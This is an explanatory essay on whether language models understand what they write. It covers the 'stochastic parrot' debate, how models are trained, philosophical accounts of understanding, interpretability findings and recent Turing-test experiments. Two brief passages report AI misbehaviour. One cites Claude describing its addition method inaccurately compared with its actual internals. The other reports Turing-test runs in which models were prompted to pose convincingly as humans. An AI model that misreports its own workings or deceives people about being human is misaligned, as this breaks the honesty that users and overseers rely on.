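# When Machine Outputs Count as Understanding: The Comparison with Human Reasoning

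## The dispute and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They usually then train it further on human ratings and on whether its answers are correct. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These chatbots write essays and fix software, but people disagree about whether they understand what they write. Much of the disagreement is about imitation. Critics see learning from human text as a reason to deny that language models understand, and defenders answer that people learn from other people's words too.

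OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the dispute was already under way within the first week. According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), ChatGPT was soon writing college essays decent enough that some professors talked of giving up grading. Critics already called such systems stochastic parrots because they join word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. The phrase came from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. On 4 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Twitter: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that she encounters this argument ridiculously often. She thinks people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their view of themselves to match.

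Altman's joke can be read in two ways. It could mean that nobody understands anything, including people. Or it could mean that people clearly do understand even though they are also parrots of a sort, so being a parrot does not rule out understanding. The second reading is the one worth debating. It is called the parity argument, and it holds that a feature people and machines share, such as imitation, cannot rule out understanding in machines unless it also rules it out in people. Judging this argument requires knowing how far a language model is an imitator, which depends on the stage of its training.

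### How a language model is made

Developers begin with a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A training program compares this forecast with the token that in fact follows and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have been a little more probable. For a text made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the quantity to be minimised is

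$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that word is 0.69. The penalty would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.01. Pretraining repeats this process over a large part of the written internet.

Pretraining is a form of imitation, since the model is scored on how well it predicts what a person wrote. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context. Models sometimes reproduce boilerplate or famous passages word for word, but most of what they generate recombines patterns from many sources rather than replaying stored texts.

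A network that has had only this training makes a poor assistant. Kelsey Piper illustrates this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) by asking the untuned version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was the president in 1880. GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented biography of "the first president ever to resign under fire" and named no one, because a phrase like her prompt tends to be followed by more prose in ordinary writing. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, so the example exaggerates the gap between an untuned model and an assistant. Larger untuned models could already produce passable questions and answers in 2020.

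To get from there to an assistant, developers first collect examples of instructions with suitable responses and train the network on them. This step, called instruction tuning, is still imitation, but of a narrower and better-chosen set of texts. Next, people compare the model's answers, developers turn their preferences into a numerical score, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The model no longer has a text to match, but produces its own answers and is trained on how much people liked them. This is closer to learning to please people than to copying them, although their tastes, including their blind spots, still shape the weights. Lin stresses that the same weights hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can remove this training afterwards like a filter.

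The remaining stage uses problems whose answers a program can check: a mathematics question with a known result, or a coding task with a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem. The checker accepts some of them, and training makes the accepted attempts more probable. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the model's attempt, and $r(x,y)$ for a reward of 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. Training then tries to raise the average reward

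$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

This formula describes reinforcement learning rather than imitation, because it does not use human sentences as targets. A line of reasoning that nobody has written down can receive as much reward as the textbook solution, while a perfect copy of a wrong solution receives none.

That settles little, for two reasons. First, the attempts come from a network that learned to write by imitating people, so the search starts from human habits of thought even when it ends up outside them. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, a program Lin cites that plays the board game Go, learned without any human data. Second, a checker that examines only the final result will reward a right answer reached by bad steps, so this training selects for correctness and only indirectly for good reasoning.

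A reader commenting on Piper's article in The Argument makes a blunter objection, that language models are next-token predictors at every stage and that later training merely shifts the predictions, while nearly all the information sits in the original network. The reader is right about the output, since a model fresh from reinforcement learning still emits a probability for each possible next token. But the meaning of "prediction" has changed, because the probabilities forecast what a human text would contain after pretraining, whereas after training on ratings and checked answers they no longer forecast any existing text and are better described as a policy for choosing what to write. How much of a finished model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training is an empirical question that neither Piper nor her reader settles.

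### What the 2021 paper claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from before most of this later training. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, either from the preceding text or, as with Google's BERT, from the words on both sides. Its table of models starts in 2019 with BERT, which had 340 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 16 gigabytes of training text. The table also includes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and ends with Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters. None of these models was trained on human ratings or checked answers.

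Most of the paper is about the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in uncurated web text, and the harm that fluent machine text can do when nobody is accountable for it. It became famous partly through a dispute at Google, which told the employees who had co-written it to remove their names. Timnit Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020, and her colleague Margaret Mitchell lost hers the following February. Lin complains that a slogan has been separated from a broad critique in which the claim about meaning was only one part. That is fair to the paper, but Bender herself uses the phrase for the narrower point. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she says it is a way to make vivid that these systems do not understand.

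Bender and colleagues give three independent grounds for denying that language models understand language. One is experimental. Models at the time scored well on tests of language understanding, but when researchers edited the tests to remove accidental cues, they found that the models had relied on those cues. This finding applies to the particular models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the work on each new generation before drawing the same conclusion about it.

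The next ground is theoretical. Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued in 2020 that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on forms therefore has no access to meaning. If the argument works, it applies to any system trained on text alone, regardless of its size or scores. It applies less easily to systems that also learn from images or from whether a program they wrote ran, though a defender could reply that the result of running a program is just another meaningless signal.

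The remaining argument from Bender and colleagues concerns communication. People make sense of one another's words by building a picture of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they cannot help doing the same with machine text. But the machine, they argue, has no communicative intent and no model of the world or the reader, so readers supply the coherence themselves. They say this is because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine cannot share any either. This seems right about how readers behave, but it does not prove that the model has no picture of the world, because what went into the training does not settle what could come out of it. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether, in getting very good at predicting text about the world, it has come to represent some of that world.

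Altman's reply challenges the step from "this system works by probability over learned forms" to "this system does not understand". It does not address the experimental ground for denying understanding, or say where a model's words would get their meaning. Bender's answer does not meet Altman's challenge, since it concerns people's motives for making the comparison and what they lose by it. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) puts the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" directly before a definition of dehumanization. A comparison can be demeaning and still be accurate, so an objection to Altman's reply needs a different argument.

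### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about whether AI systems are "parrots" are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the system understands, whether its output is evidence that it does, or whether the output helps readers understand something. The answer to any of these can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Whether the system understands is a question about the system itself, including any software that developers wrap around the model. That software can search, run code or consult a database, so the combination can do things the bare model cannot. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who denies that the model understands may or may not also mean to deny that the combination does. The answer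 also depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some tie it to ability, others to a connection with the world or to experience.

An outside observer who infers understanding from a model's good answers can be misled. The most common reason is contamination, the presence of a test problem or its solution in the model's training data. An examiner learns little from a student's flawless answers if the student has already seen the exam paper. The student may still have been able to solve the problems, so contamination makes the answers poor evidence of ability without showing that the ability is missing. Contamination is also hard to rule out, because the solution may appear in the data as a paraphrase or on a discussion page, and because, as Bender and colleagues complained, developers collect datasets too large to document afterwards. The surest precaution is to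 use problems written after the training data were collected.

Some critics go further and hold that correct output is no evidence at all. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that a language model's output, when correct, is correct "just by chance", and compared consulting one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock replies to any question. Taken literally, this is false. The toy's replies have no connection with the question, but chance cannot explain the accuracy of PaperQA2, a system that has a language model retrieve and read scientific papers. Lin reports that it reached 85.2 per cent precision on expert questions about the literature, against 73.8 per cent for PhD-level people with internet access and up to a week per set of questions. Bender's remark makes more sense as the claim that nothing in the process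 is directed at truth. That was reasonable about a pure text predictor, but it is harder to defend about a model whose developers rewarded it for correct answers. Still, high accuracy only rules out luck, and a system can be reliable for reasons other than understanding.

Whether readers gain understanding from a text is a separate question. A sailor can learn a good deal from a tide table, which understands nothing. Fluent text can also leave people believing they have understood something when they have not. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Even when the output is correct, the person reading it may not take it in. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than a control group of physicians on diagnostic reasoning, but physicians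 who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial measured diagnosis rather than understanding, but it gives reason not to assume that users gain whatever a system can produce.

"Understanding" should also be distinguished from related terms, which public argument tends to conflate with it. The journalist Tyler Austin Harper, whom Piper criticises in The Argument, wrote in 2025 that language models do not understand anything, are not emotionally intelligent, and are not smart in any recognisably human sense. These are different claims that require different evidence.

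Intelligence is a general ability to solve problems and reach goals, while understanding is always of something in particular. Someone of average intelligence may perfectly understand carburettors that baffle a brilliant person.

A person can know an isolated fact by taking someone's word for it. If a mechanic tells a driver that the head gasket failed, the driver knows that it failed, but may have no idea why that stops the car or what else would have stopped it.

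A system is conscious if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Accounts differ on whether understanding requires consciousness. Lin, for instance, holds that current models have a good deal of "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack consciousness and the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

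## What counts as understanding

Lin's "functional understanding" is one of several proposals about what understanding is, and a machine can satisfy one proposal but not another. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, sort the proposals into two families. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. On model-based accounts, it means having the right sort of internal representation or procedure. For either family, philosophers sometimes also require conscious experience or a history that connects the system with the thing it understands.

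A short proof from school mathematics helps show where the accounts differ. The square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose some fraction $a/b$, in lowest terms, did equal it. Then $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a^2$ is even, and therefore $a$ is even. Writing $a$ as $2c$ gives $4c^2 = 2b^2$, so $b^2 = 2c^2$, and $b$ is even too. But a fraction in lowest terms cannot have both an even numerator and an even denominator, so no such fraction exists.

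Suppose three students have studied the proof that √2 is irrational. Mei has memorised it and can write it out perfectly. Adam can adapt it to √3 by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3" throughout, which gives a correct proof. But he would do the same for 4 and "prove" that √4 is irrational, when it is 2, because he does not notice that 4 can divide $a^2$ without dividing $a$. Wendy can explain why the proof works. Each prime factor of a square number appears an even number of times, so $a^2$ contains an even number of 2s while $2b^2$ contains an odd number, and they cannot be equal. She can also see that the argument holds for 3 and 8 and has to fail for 4.

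### Understanding as performance

The most exact definition comes from two computer scientists, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*. They hold that understanding a subject is nothing over and above answering questions about it well enough, so that looking inside the answerer adds nothing. For them a subject consists of a set of questions $Q$, a probability distribution $\Delta$ over those questions, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a score $S(q,a)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer to each question. They call an answer that scores 0 ridiculous. A system that gives the answer $\mathrm{ans}(q)$ to each question $q$ understands the subject if and only if

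$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta}\,[\,S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))\,] \ge PG \quad\text{and}\quad P_{q\sim\Delta}\,[\,S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q)) = 0\,] \le RID.$$

The average score must reach a passing grade, $PG$, which they suggest setting at 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer must not exceed a very small limit, $RID$. With a limit of about 0.0005, the system has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without giving a ridiculous answer.

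If the subject is "Is √n irrational?" for every whole number n from 2 to 100, with all the questions equally likely and scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, only Wendy passes. Mei fails because she knows only one of the 99 answers. Adam says yes every time and averages 0.91, comfortably above the passing grade, because only nine of the numbers are perfect squares. He still fails, because his nine wrong answers are ridiculous by definition and 9 in 99 is far above the limit. If the subject were just the proof for √2, all three would pass, provided Mei still recognised the question when her teacher reworded it. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions.

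Confirming that a machine meets the second condition is expensive. If it gives no absurd answers to 1,000 random questions, an examiner still cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an absurd-answer rate of 0.3 per cent, which is several times the limit. Ruling out rates above the limit takes about 10,000 questions, which costs about $100,000 if a person marks each answer for $10. Showing that a machine does not understand costs less. If 1 per cent of its answers are absurd, 1,000 questions are enough.

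Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define an explanation as a definite procedure that would also answer many other questions, such as an equation or a program. Wendy's rule about prime factors, for example, answers all 99 questions. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's own example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. Once the machine has supplied its procedure for multiplying, the examiner can ask only about literature, and each question is then as useful for estimating the average score as four drawn from the whole mixture.

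Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that this saving assumes the machine used the procedure it gave and would use it reliably elsewhere. Either assumption can be wrong. Mei could memorise Wendy's rule too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude described adding two numbers by carrying the one, but researchers who traced its internal workings found a different method.

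The philosopher Alison Hills gives explanation a larger role. In her 2016 account, a person understands why something is so when they have the relationship between the fact and its reason under their control. They must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in a similar case where the details have changed. A driver who has only heard from a mechanic that the head gasket failed has at most the first of these abilities. Mei is not much better off with her proof. Wendy has all four abilities. Adam can handle some new cases but cannot say what makes them work, so it seems natural to say that he partly understands.

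On Hills's account, a machine would have to be able to explain, infer and apply in cases it has not met before. The clearest evidence that it does not understand would be that it explains a rule and then fails to use it. High scores alone would not show that it understands, because a machine could get them while lacking one of these abilities. A machine with all of the abilities could still give an absurd answer to one question in every hundred, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition does not allow.

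### Understanding as insight into structure

Many philosophers think that abilities like Wendy's result from understanding, and that understanding itself is a grasp of how things are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping how the items in a body of information explain and support one another. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, stresses how the parts of a system depend on one another. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and James Woodward's account of it is the most useful for testing machines. As Chen and colleagues present it, grasping a system means being able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Someone who understands a car engine knows what would happen if the gasket failed and which parts could fail without stopping the car.

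Wendy can say whether the proof's conclusion would still hold if the number under the root were different. She correctly says that it would hold for 8 but not for 4, while Adam is right about 8 and wrong about 4. The criterion for a machine is that its answers should change when someone alters a fact they depend on, and stay the same when someone alters only the wording.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use. Queloz and Beckmann therefore class him with Hills rather than with Kvanvig and Grimm. According to the summary of *Henk De Regt*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, understanding in his sense requires neither awareness nor truth, and he and his colleagues have begun work on a benchmark for degrees of understanding in both people and machines. The claim that understanding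 does not require truth is controversial. Physicists learn from imaginary planes without friction, which suggests that false assumptions can help people understand. Opponents reply that the help comes from the accurate parts of the model. If de Regt is right, a simplification or an error in a machine's picture of the world does not automatically count against its understanding.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute hold that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models of things, situations and oneself that include knowledge of causes. Such models let people predict, draw analogies, reason about what did not happen, test ideas by intervening, and explain themselves to others. Good models are also compact. Kepler's ellipses accounted for the motions of the planets more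 simply than Ptolemy's circles upon circles, and Newton's gravity did so more simply still.

This account fits the students well in one way, because Wendy's fact about prime factors replaces 99 separate answers. But mathematics contains no causes, so applying the account to a proof means replacing "causal" with something broader, such as "structural". In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) offers a broader formula, in which an agent understands a property of a system when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the system, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep learning often achieves this but usually falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it unifies its subject only weakly.

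On a model-based account, test scores are evidence of understanding but do not constitute it. Newton's formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it can score lower on a test than a table of measurements. But as Chen and colleagues point out, only the formula represents how distance depends on time. Discovering that a machine's right answers come from accidental cues would count against its understanding. A good model is not quite enough, though. A physics student whose brain encoded Newton's law but who kept misapplying it would hardly understand gravitation.

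Queloz and Beckmann propose that a language model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", their term for internal structure that matches the relevant parts of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The model must have this circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. Sound circuitry can consist of several rough methods that work only in combination, and the combination can vary from case to case. This makes their criterion more lenient than one that requires a single tidy mental model, but also harder to check, because finding one circuit inactive does not rule out that a different sound circuit produced the output.

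### Words and the things they stand for

Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text alone gives no access to meaning. For them, understanding requires a link between words and the world. They define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what a speaker can intend to communicate with it. The intention concerns something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering the intention from it.

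"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B, the octopus can send back the kind of compliment B used to send, but it has no idea what a coconut is. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

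The octopus story combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that a system trained on form alone will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. For language models, this has not held up well in the bear example, because chatbots readily offer advice about bears, having been trained on far more text about them than one cable would carry. Bender and Koller can answer that more text only postpones failure, and that the octopus understood nothing even while its small talk succeeded. Their argument then rests on their definition of meaning, which their opponents dispute in two ways.

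One reply is that a word's meaning lies largely in what follows from it and how it connects with other words. Mitchell and Krakauer quote researchers who think language models "likely capture important aspects of meaning" for this reason. Piantadosi (2024) uses an idea from logic called Church encoding to explain how such meaning could arise in systems that work with lists of numbers. In Church's scheme, the number three is the operation of doing something three times. It refers to no object, but it behaves as three should when combined with other numbers. The reply is convincing for words like "three" and "irrational", and perhaps for "mortgage". It is weaker for "tickle", Mitchell and Krakauer's example of a word that people understand by connecting it with a sensation. In a 2022 survey they cite, 480 language-technology researchers split almost evenly, with 51 per cent saying that a model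 trained only on text could one day understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The other reply is that text supplies the link to the world that words need. People who never met Napoleon can refer to him because they learned his name from others, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Chen and colleagues report the argument that language models belong to such chains too, since the people who wrote their training texts were suitably connected to Napoleon and to strawberries. By this standard, even the octopus refers to coconuts. Critics respond that the link requires the senses and bodily movement, or an intention to communicate.

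The chain may well be enough for reference, but referring to something takes little knowledge of it. Hilary Putnam observed that he could use the words "elm" and "beech" to refer to the right trees without being able to tell them apart. If a language model has only reference, it can talk about coconuts without understanding much about them.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues that even a system that only shuffles symbols must identify each symbol and its place in the sequence, so it already handles "minimal semantic contents". But recognising a mark as the word "coconut" falls far short of knowing that the word stands for a fruit. According to Havlík, Anders Søgaard thinks that models can in principle acquire reference, but that pointing at things remains a crucial part of understanding language.

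The criterion for a machine depends on how strict the required link is. The strict version requires sensors or a body, so a machine trained only on text fails it. The looser version accepts a chain of human writers, but weakening that chain would be a problem, for instance by training a model mostly on text that other models wrote. Neither version separates Mei from Wendy, because both learned about √2 from the same teacher and both can measure the diagonal of a square.

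### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Some philosophers hold that a being without experience cannot understand, or cannot understand certain things. Their argument is strongest when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Turner, in which a girl of 13 talks about love and her mother replies that she has no idea what it is. The mother means that her daughter has not felt love, even if she knows the word. Empathy with someone who is grieving may similarly require knowing what grief feels like.

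A more ambitious argument is that understanding even ordinary facts can require conscious experience, because it can involve imagination. Someone can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give a deeper understanding of that fact, or perhaps a different kind. If this depends on the conscious experience of imagining, a machine without experience would lack that understanding.

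Søgaard, following Daniel Dennett's criticism of John Searle, objects that people often understand language unconsciously. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could reply that this only happens in beings who are conscious in general. Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which understanding love consists in having a good mental model of it, though having been in love may be the only way to build that model. A machine that somehow arrived at the same model without having been in love would then understand love too.

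If understanding requires consciousness, a machine must have the relevant experience to understand. There is no accepted way to measure experience, so we cannot currently test whether any machine meets this requirement. The requirement also does little to distinguish between the students, who are all conscious. Mei may even feel that she understands her proof, but such feelings are an unreliable guide. Anyone who requires consciousness therefore needs another condition to explain what Wendy has and Mei lacks, so it makes sense to treat consciousness as an addition to the other accounts rather than a rival.

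### A language model under the same accounts

A chatbot will prove that √2 is irrational if asked, but its answer shows very little about whether it understands the proof. The proof appears in many textbooks and web pages, so Mei, Adam and Wendy would look the same on this question. Applying the accounts to less familiar problems is more informative.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models met the question-answering standard only in very narrow subjects, such as which city is the capital of which country, and invariably failed in larger or more demanding ones. That conclusion needs to be rechecked for newer systems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But an olympiad has only six problems. Solving them well suggests that a model can earn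 the passing grade, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model gives an absurd answer less than once in 2,000 questions.

The awkward cases on Hills's account are those in which a model can explain something but not do it. Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to complete such a poem, it matched "out" with "soft", but when they asked whether those words rhyme, it said they do not. The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. Queloz and Beckmann, who recount the case, think that goes too far, because a model that can state the rule and spot the error has more than the appearance of understanding. On Hills's view this looks like partial understanding, as in Adam's case, though Adam can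 apply a method he cannot explain. One failure in one older model is little evidence about present systems, but it shows why it is risky to infer, as a teacher usually would, that a model that explains something well also grasps it well. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the same doubt about fluent explanations in general.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman that is relevant to the dependence account. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 answered this familiar version correctly. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered "chocolate". The dependence account counts this as a failure because the answer stayed the same when the fact it depended on changed. Later researchers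 found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated what transparency implies. The model may therefore have grasped that people's beliefs depend on what they see, but failed to infer that the person could see into the bag.

On model-based accounts, judging whether a system understands requires examining its internal workings. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances, as a doctor might. The researchers found that the description had activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, which the prompt never named. When they suppressed this representation, the model's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis it had also been representing. This is good evidence that the model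 used a representation of the disease to reach its answer and did more than associate words. The evidence covers one type of case in one small model, and Queloz and Beckmann claim only that it supports local trust.

Evidence about a model's internal workings can also overturn a judgement based on its behaviour. Researchers trained a small network to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its turns were nearly always legal, but its errors implied impossible streets, and it performed poorly when detours were forced on it. The researchers concluded that it was far from having recovered the city's map. In 2026 Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague reported finding an accurate map inside the same network and traced the errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position. If they are right, the network resembles the physics student who knows the law but misapplies it. Whether that counts as understanding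 depends on how much weight an account of understanding gives to the map's control over the output.

A model trained only on text meets the loose requirement for reference but not the strict one. A model that also learns from images has a stronger claim, though someone who thinks meaning must be grounded in bodily experience would still object that it has never handled a coconut or any other object. Whether any of these models is conscious remains an open question.

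### Degrees, subjects and people

Each of these accounts allows understanding to come in degrees. On a model-based account, understanding deepens as the model rests on more basic principles. Newton's laws give a deeper understanding of planetary motion than Kepler's, because Kepler's follow from them. On an ability-based account, understanding deepens as performance becomes better or broader. On accounts that require links to the world or experience, it can vary with how direct the links are or how rich the experience is. A person who has tasted strawberries may understand them better than one who has only read about them.

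Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does. The distinction is useful for people too. A brilliant surgeon at the end of a double shift has deep understanding with a weak hold, while a clerk who applies one simple rule without fail has shallow understanding with a strong hold. Both will make mistakes, and it may be hard to tell from the mistakes alone which kind of person made them.

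Understanding also varies by subject, so whether language models understand depends on which model is meant and what it is supposed to understand. Keller and Eisenmann complain that critics often find a task at which people succeed and models fail, and infer that the models lack the whole capacity. That inference is invalid because the capacity is not all or nothing and varies even among people. Success at one task does not establish the whole capacity either.

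Applied consistently, several of the accounts deny that people understand many topics. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow for occasional lapses, but few adults multiplying large numbers by hand could meet their suggested limit. If an examiner scored each wrong product as 0, they would have to slip less than once in 2,000 attempts. By Hills's standard, someone who knows that antibiotics do not cure colds but cannot say why does not understand why. People also tend to overestimate how well they could explain everyday things.

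Experts can fail a model-based test of understanding in their own field. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the old complaint that physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate superbly without a conceptual understanding of what they are calculating. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they accept a proof in which every step is certified but cannot grasp or reuse its ideas.

The strict requirement of sensory contact is the hardest to accept, because it implies that a woman blind from birth cannot understand the word "scarlet." She may know that scarlet is a shade of red, that it is closer to orange than to blue, and that people associate it with danger and cardinals. She is missing something about scarlet, but it would be odd to say that she does not understand the word.

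## What a good answer shows about the process behind it

Mei and Wendy can both write out a perfect proof that √2 is irrational, so the proof alone does not show a teacher which of them understands it. An answer is evidence of understanding only to the extent that it would have been less likely without understanding. If $U$ is the claim that someone understands and $A$ is the answer they gave, probability theory puts it this way:

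$$\frac{P(U\mid A)}{P(\text{not }U\mid A)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)} \times \frac{P(A\mid U)}{P(A\mid \text{not }U)}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. For the memorised proof it is about 1, so the proof should not change the teacher's opinion. Suppose the teacher then asks about √12, and a student replies that it is irrational because 12 has only one factor of 3. Wendy would nearly always say something like that, and Mei might manage it once in 50 tries. The fraction is then about 50, so a teacher who began with even odds should end with odds of about 50 to 1.

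Nobody is sure how often a system that understood nothing would produce answers this good, and most of the dispute about language models is over that question.

### Passing for a person

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" because answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be the person, and has to say which is which. He predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also compared the game to an oral examination, used to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". That comparison assumes that the interrogator asks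 for reasons and changes the example.

Controlled versions of the game are recent. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people for a simplified version in which each interrogator talked to one witness for five minutes and judged whether it was human. They instructed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to measure how readily people would judge even a simple program to be human.

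Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original arrangement in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The interrogator conversed with two witnesses side by side, one a person and one a machine, and had to pick the person. The researchers ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. They then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. Dolan (2026) reports the results of the longer games in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often interrogators judged each witness to be the human.

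| Witness | One witness, 5 min | Two witnesses, 5 min | Two witnesses, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 with persona | 50% | – | – |
| GPT-4 with persona | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | – | 21% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | – | 38% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | – | 36% | – |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | – | 73% | – |
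| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Real people | 67% | – | – |

A perfect imitator in the two-witness game would score 50 per cent, because the interrogator could only guess. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the earlier experiment on the grounds that, by Turing's logic, a machine should never beat people at being human. That seems right. GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent shows that the interrogators could tell it from a person, but they usually chose it as the human because they had the wrong idea of what a person sounds like.

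GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers gave it a character to play, but its understanding of the world presumably did not double. GPT-4o, without a character, did no better than ELIZA, though nobody thinks the two are equally capable. The score is therefore a poor measure of understanding, at least as these interrogators played the game. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They often explained their verdicts by style, including typing errors, and some took ignorance as a sign of humanity. A model that displayed everything it knew would have been identified as a machine. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

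The result looks fairly solid, though it depends on who is judging. LLaMa with a persona scored 65 per cent against online workers but only 45 per cent against undergraduates, who could quiz each other about their campus. Critics thought the five-minute games were too easy, but GPT-5 also passed at 15 minutes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, in a three-party test that 36 people completed in May 2026. These results show that models can keep up an unscripted conversation on topics the interrogator chooses. A demanding oral examination would be better evidence of understanding, but the model would have to take it without the persona of a bored teenager.

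### The room and the lookup table

John Searle and Ned Block each argued, from an imaginary case, that even a perfect performance before the best interrogator would not be enough.

In a thought experiment published in 1980, Searle imagines sitting in a closed room while people pass Chinese writing under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he has an English rulebook for choosing which characters to send back, and the rules are so good that readers outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands none of the conversation. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

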